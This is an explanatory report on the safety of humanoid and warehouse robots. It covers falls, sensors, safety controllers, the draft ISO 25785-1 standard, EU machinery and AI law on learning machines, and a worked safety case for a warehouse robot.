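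Making a robot lighter reduces the energy of a fall proportionally but doesn't change the speed of the head. A shorter robot falls with less energy, its head moves more slowly, and the area in which it can hit someone is smaller. Both changes limit what the robot can lift and reach. Agility instead made Digit 5 heavier and taller than its predecessor, with a new leg design that can repeatedly lift 22.7 kg. Padding would reduce the peak force of an impact, but Prather and Keller found only two makers, 1X and Clone, whose robots did not have hard shells.

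Tactile skin, a layer of touch sensors over the robot's body, can detect a hand that the cameras have missed. If an arm moves at half a metre per second and reacts within 20 milliseconds, it travels at most a centimetre after touching someone before it starts to brake. The skin helps with a slow push or a trapped finger, but it does little in a fall, because the robot can't stop falling when it detects a person underneath.

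Keeping people at a distance protects them from both kicks and falls, but it takes more room than most warehouse aisles have to spare. In the rod model, a falling robot reaches 1.7 metres from its feet, and someone walking towards it covers another 1.9 metres in the 1.2 seconds before it lands. The total is about 3.6 metres, three times the 1.19 metres calculated earlier for a factory arm, and it does not include any allowance for outstretched arms or sensor errors.

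Sensors on walls or ceilings can cover areas that shelves block from the robot's own cameras. Fort Robotics, a Philadelphia company, makes controllers that combine such signals and send a humanoid a person's position and pose.

### A guard that cannot just switch the robot off

Unlike a factory arm's safety controller, a humanoid's has to keep the legs working while it stops everything else. The robot's balancing software, motors and sensors therefore become part of the safety function and have to be as reliable as that function requires. To show from operation alone that dangerous falls are as rare as performance level d requires (at most one per million hours), Agility would have to run its robots without a dangerous fall for about 46 times their total hours so far.

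Digit 5 has a separate safety controller that triggers the robot's responses when someone gets too close. The chip designer Nvidia, which supplies its computing hardware, argues that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often so that the robot can keep working when conditions allow. More communication reduces needless stops, but it also gives a fault in one computer more ways to affect the other. A possible compromise is a small backup program that can only lower the robot to the floor and that takes over regardless of what the main computer commands. Engineers could test that one movement much more thoroughly than everything else the robot does.

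### The standard in preparation

Existing standards do not fully cover balancing robots in factories. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes such robots, the one for industrial arms does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots does not apply in industry.

ISO 25785-1, from the international standards organisation ISO, is meant to fill these gaps. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels. Robots on stable wheeled bases come under a separate draft for ISO's standard on other industrial mobile robots. A second part of 25785 will cover installing balancing robots for particular jobs.

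Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. In September 2026 the draft was still under committee review, after which ISO's member countries were to vote on it. The Wall Street Journal reports that the expert panel expects to publish the standard by mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project to adopt it in Europe.

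Until then, makers rely on general standards for assessing risks and designing safety functions, and often use fences to keep people away from the robots. The American standard R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots does not exclude legged machines, but Prather and Keller note that it considers tipping only from loads that are too heavy or too far out. Agility is also contributing to a North American technical report, R15.108, and is preparing its own safety case for Digit 5. Without an agreed stability test, each maker has to prove by its own methods that its robot is safe enough, and customers have little basis for comparing the results.

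The new standard will not apply in homes or places open to the public. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, even in a factory. It would not have covered the show in Xinjiang. Care robots have their own standard, ISO 13482, but Prather and Keller read it as requiring little more on stability than that the robot be stable enough. China may act sooner. In December 2026 its industry ministry began consulting on plans for mandatory national standards, including separate ones for the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoids.

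## European law on machines that learn

China is still consulting on its rules for humanoids, but the European Union has already passed a law that covers most working robots. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. According to the preamble to the adopted text, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), lawmakers replaced the directive because it had gaps in its coverage of newer machines, which can learn new actions and may soon work in unstructured places such as building sites.

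The regulation covers factory arms and warehouse robots. It excludes cars, which have their own approval rules, and most electrical household appliances, such as robot vacuum cleaners, which come under other laws. A humanoid that does housework is harder to classify. Exhibitors at trade fairs may show a machine that does not comply with the regulation if they post a sign disclosing this and protect people during demonstrations. The preamble says such displays would not present any safety risk, which is hard to reconcile with the humanoid that kicked a child at a public show in Xinjiang.

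### What the manufacturer has to do

The Machinery Regulation requires a manufacturer to first assess a machine's risks, then remove hazards by design where possible, add protection against those that remain, and warn users only about what is left. The assessment also has to cover the machine's later life, including planned software updates and any intended change in behaviour as the machine learns, but not changes that nobody could foresee. For example, if a company sells a kitchen robot that is meant to learn to use knives next year, it has to assess the risks of knife use before the sale.

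The regulation limits what a machine may learn. Its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change them in ways that could be hazardous, even while the machine is learning. A warehouse robot could therefore learn a faster route, but it could not learn to exceed its speed limit near people, even if nobody had stepped in front of it for a month.

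Faults and errors in the control system must not lead to hazardous situations, and the system must withstand foreseeable attacks. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must show which software it is running and keep evidence of any change to it. It must also store a log of its safety software versions for five years and, if it learns, data on its software's safety decisions for one year. These records would help explain accidents, but authorities may request them only to check that the machine complies, so the rule gives injured workers and outside researchers no access.

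Losing power or a network connection must not create a hazard either. This rule is demanding for a two-legged robot, but another provision allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements, so the robot could sit down before switching off. Where current technology cannot meet a requirement, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible. This makes it possible to sell a humanoid legally, but someone has to judge whether the manufacturer has come close enough.

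Separate rules cover remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines. A supervisor may only start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position, and only when they can see the area, directly or through cameras. The machine must perform its safety functions whatever the supervisor orders, and it must not run if the supervision system is inactive. That last requirement suits a warehouse, where a stopped robot is usually harmless, but it would have made things worse at San Francisco's junctions during the blackout.

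### Who checks the machine

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories for which they must hire a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has authorised to do such assessments. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, the manufacturer's whole quality system or each individual machine. Four of the categories are older kinds of equipment, such as vehicle lifts. The other two cover safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", one for components sold separately and one for systems built into a machine.

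The table shows how the rules would probably apply to the parts of a warehouse robot.

| Part | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Laser scanner that detects people, built to a European standard covering all the relevant requirements | The manufacturer may do it |
| Laser scanner not built to such a standard | A notified body |
| Learned person detector that slows the robot | A notified body |
| Learned route planner with no safety function | The manufacturer |

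The third row depends on the term "self-evolving", which the regulation never defines. The term clearly covers a detector that keeps learning after it is sold. Most person detectors, however, learn only at the factory, and the manufacturer then freezes them. On a broad reading these count too, because they learned their behaviour from data rather than from hand-written rules. On a narrow reading they don't, and the manufacturer could assess a frozen detector itself if it followed a suitable standard. The broad reading fits the engineering better, since a frozen detector can miss a crouching worker as easily as one that keeps learning.

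When the learned system is built into a machine, only that system must undergo outside assessment. A notified body could therefore approve a robot's person detector without examining its route planner, even if the planner keeps steering the robot towards busy aisles.

Anyone who makes a *substantial modification* takes on the manufacturer's duties and must arrange a new assessment, though consumers who alter their own machines are exempt. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it increases the danger, and it requires new protective measures. A software update announced in the original risk assessment therefore does not count. The manufacturer must still ensure that the updated machine complies, which matters because planned updates can also create danger, as one did when it made Waymo's cars pass school buses.

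### The AI Act and the change of 2026

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, has applied in stages since 2025. It treats AI as *high-risk* if the AI is either a safety component of a product or the product itself, and the product needs an outside assessment. Developers of high-risk AI must meet requirements for risk management, the quality of training and test data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They must also monitor the system after the sale and report serious incidents.

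The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act's definition of a safety component in July 2026. AI now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience or efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A learned program that moves a robot arm is probably a safety component under this definition, because an error could swing the arm at a worker. But if a conventional scanner protects the worker, the Machinery Regulation does not require an outside assessment of the arm, so the program probably isn't high-risk. This rewards manufacturers for pairing a complex program with a simple guard. It also means no outsider has to check the program for hazards the guard cannot measure, such as a knife in the gripper. The European Commission has issued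 draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that provide a consistent level of protection.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
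| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment of learned safety functions |
| 2 August 2027 | Original date for the AI Act's high-risk rules on AI in products |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for those rules, and the latest date for the matching rules on machinery |

The first date comes from the law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For about 18 months, therefore, a notified body will have to assess learned safety functions in machinery, but the AI-specific requirements will not yet apply.

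### What the law leaves to standards

The Machinery Regulation's section on the "safety and reliability of control systems" sets no maximum failure rate. Read literally, its rule that a fault must not lead to a hazardous situation would require zero dangerous failures, which no machine achieves. Engineers get their numbers from technical standards. Performance level d, for example, limits dangerous failures to one per million hours.

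A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows one, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Under the Omnibus, manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act until one for high-risk AI in machinery is listed, which implies that none had been listed in July 2026. However, lawmakers cited the late arrival of standards as a reason for postponing the AI Act's requirements.

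ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report from 2024, classifies AI by its role, which can range from performing a safety function to having no influence on one, and by how well engineers can justify trusting it. Existing safety standards are enough for some AI, while other AI needs additional methods, such as a conventional monitor. For the rest, engineers know of no adequate set of methods. The report contains only guidance, but the committee behind it has been preparing binding requirements in a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

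ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on one standard for component failures and another for systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. Developers turn a vehicle's safety goals into requirements for the AI and its data. If a car has to detect pedestrians at night, the training and test data need enough examples of them, and the developers have to document why they consider the number sufficient. They also keep checking the system once it is on the road.

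UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, the structured argument that Waymo also uses before a release. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, was the standard's main author. The standard lists many hazards and mistakes that the argument must address, and it calls for assessors independent of the developers. Developers have to propose and defend a failure rate themselves, since the standard does not set one that every product must meet.

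### A safety case for a warehouse robot

Suppose a robot carries boxes through warehouse aisles at 1.5 metres per second. A certified laser scanner stops it when anything is in its path. The scanner can't distinguish a worker from a trolley beside the path, so a camera system trained to detect people slows the robot to 0.3 metres per second when someone is near. The lower speed matters when a worker steps out too close for the robot to stop from full speed. Both speeds are invented.

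| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this warehouse, each robot hits a person at more than 0.3 metres per second at most twice per million hours |
| Argument | Such a collision requires either a scanner failure or a person whom the detector misses and who then steps out too close; each causes at most one collision per million hours |
| Evidence | The scanner's certificate for level d; 6,000 varied test encounters without a missed person; 30,000 recorded encounters in which nobody stepped out too close |
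| Assumptions | Only trained staff are present; a robot passes at most 20 people an hour; the lights are on and the lens is clean; people the detector misses step out no more often than others |
| Change that would void it | The warehouse lets customers in to collect their orders |

By the 3/n rule, the tests show that the detector misses at most 1 person in 2,000, and the records show that at most 1 in 10,000 steps out too close. The rate of collisions from missed people is therefore at most

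20 × 1/2,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 per million hours

Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. The case also leaves out worn brakes and falling boxes, which would need separate arguments.

The last assumption is the weakest. A worker bending down behind a pallet is hard for the camera to detect and may not see the robot either. If the people the detector misses step out ten times as often as others, these collisions rise to 10 per million hours. An assessor should therefore ask for tests with partly hidden people.

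Letting customers in would void the case even if the robot worked as before. The test images contain no children or wheelchair users, customers don't know to keep clear, and the robot might pass far more than 20 people an hour. Retraining the detector would void only part of the case. The manufacturer would have to repeat the 6,000 tests, but the scanner's certificate and the records of how staff move would still be valid.

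Under UL 4600, developers should also monitor whether their assumptions hold. The robot could save an image for staff to check whenever the scanner detects something moving that the camera has not reported as a person. The case allows each robot to miss one person per 100 hours. If ten robots together miss people much more often than once every ten hours, the claim no longer has support.

Even a sound safety case does not establish that the claimed collision rate is low enough. At two collisions per million hours, 100 robots each running 5,000 hours a year would average one collision a year. The Machinery Regulation requires technical documents that describe, where appropriate, the data, testing and limitations of an autonomous machine whose safety depends on sensors. Most of the evidence in the table would fit there, but the regulation does not explicitly require a safety case. Leveson has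 warned that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Assessors should therefore look for evidence against the claim, such as the bending worker.

### Double regulation and delay

Without the Omnibus, this robot's manufacturer would have had to satisfy two laws for one detector. The Omnibus states that the two laws might overlap and that delays in standards and national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected. Many people considered the original timetable unrealistic, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

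Cost is a serious concern because about 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized. If an outside assessment cost €100,000, it would add €20 to the price of each robot for a company that sells 5,000 of them, but €2,000 for one that sells 50. The small company might drop the learned detector and sell a robot that stops for every trolley, or one that doesn't slow down for people at all. The Omnibus removes the duplicate procedures, but the requirements on data, monitoring and incident reports are due to return through the Machinery Regulation.

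Consumer and worker advocates have reason to worry about the delay. For products that remain directly under the AI Act, such as surgical robots, the new rules apply to a model already on the market only if its design changes significantly. A company could introduce a model in July 2028 and for years keep selling new units that don't meet the new rules. The Omnibus does not specify whether the Commission will allow the same for machinery.

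Despite the delay, learned safety functions in machinery will need assessment by a notified body from January 2027. The greater problem is that, without a harmonised standard, one body might accept 6,000 test encounters and another might demand 60,000, and the manufacturer can choose which body examines its sample product. Authorities can order a company to fix or withdraw a machine that is dangerous even though it complies with the law, but they have to learn of the danger first. The Machinery Regulation obliges manufacturers to report a dangerous machine when they have reason to believe that it doesn't comply. The broader duty to report serious incidents may not apply to machinery until August 2028.
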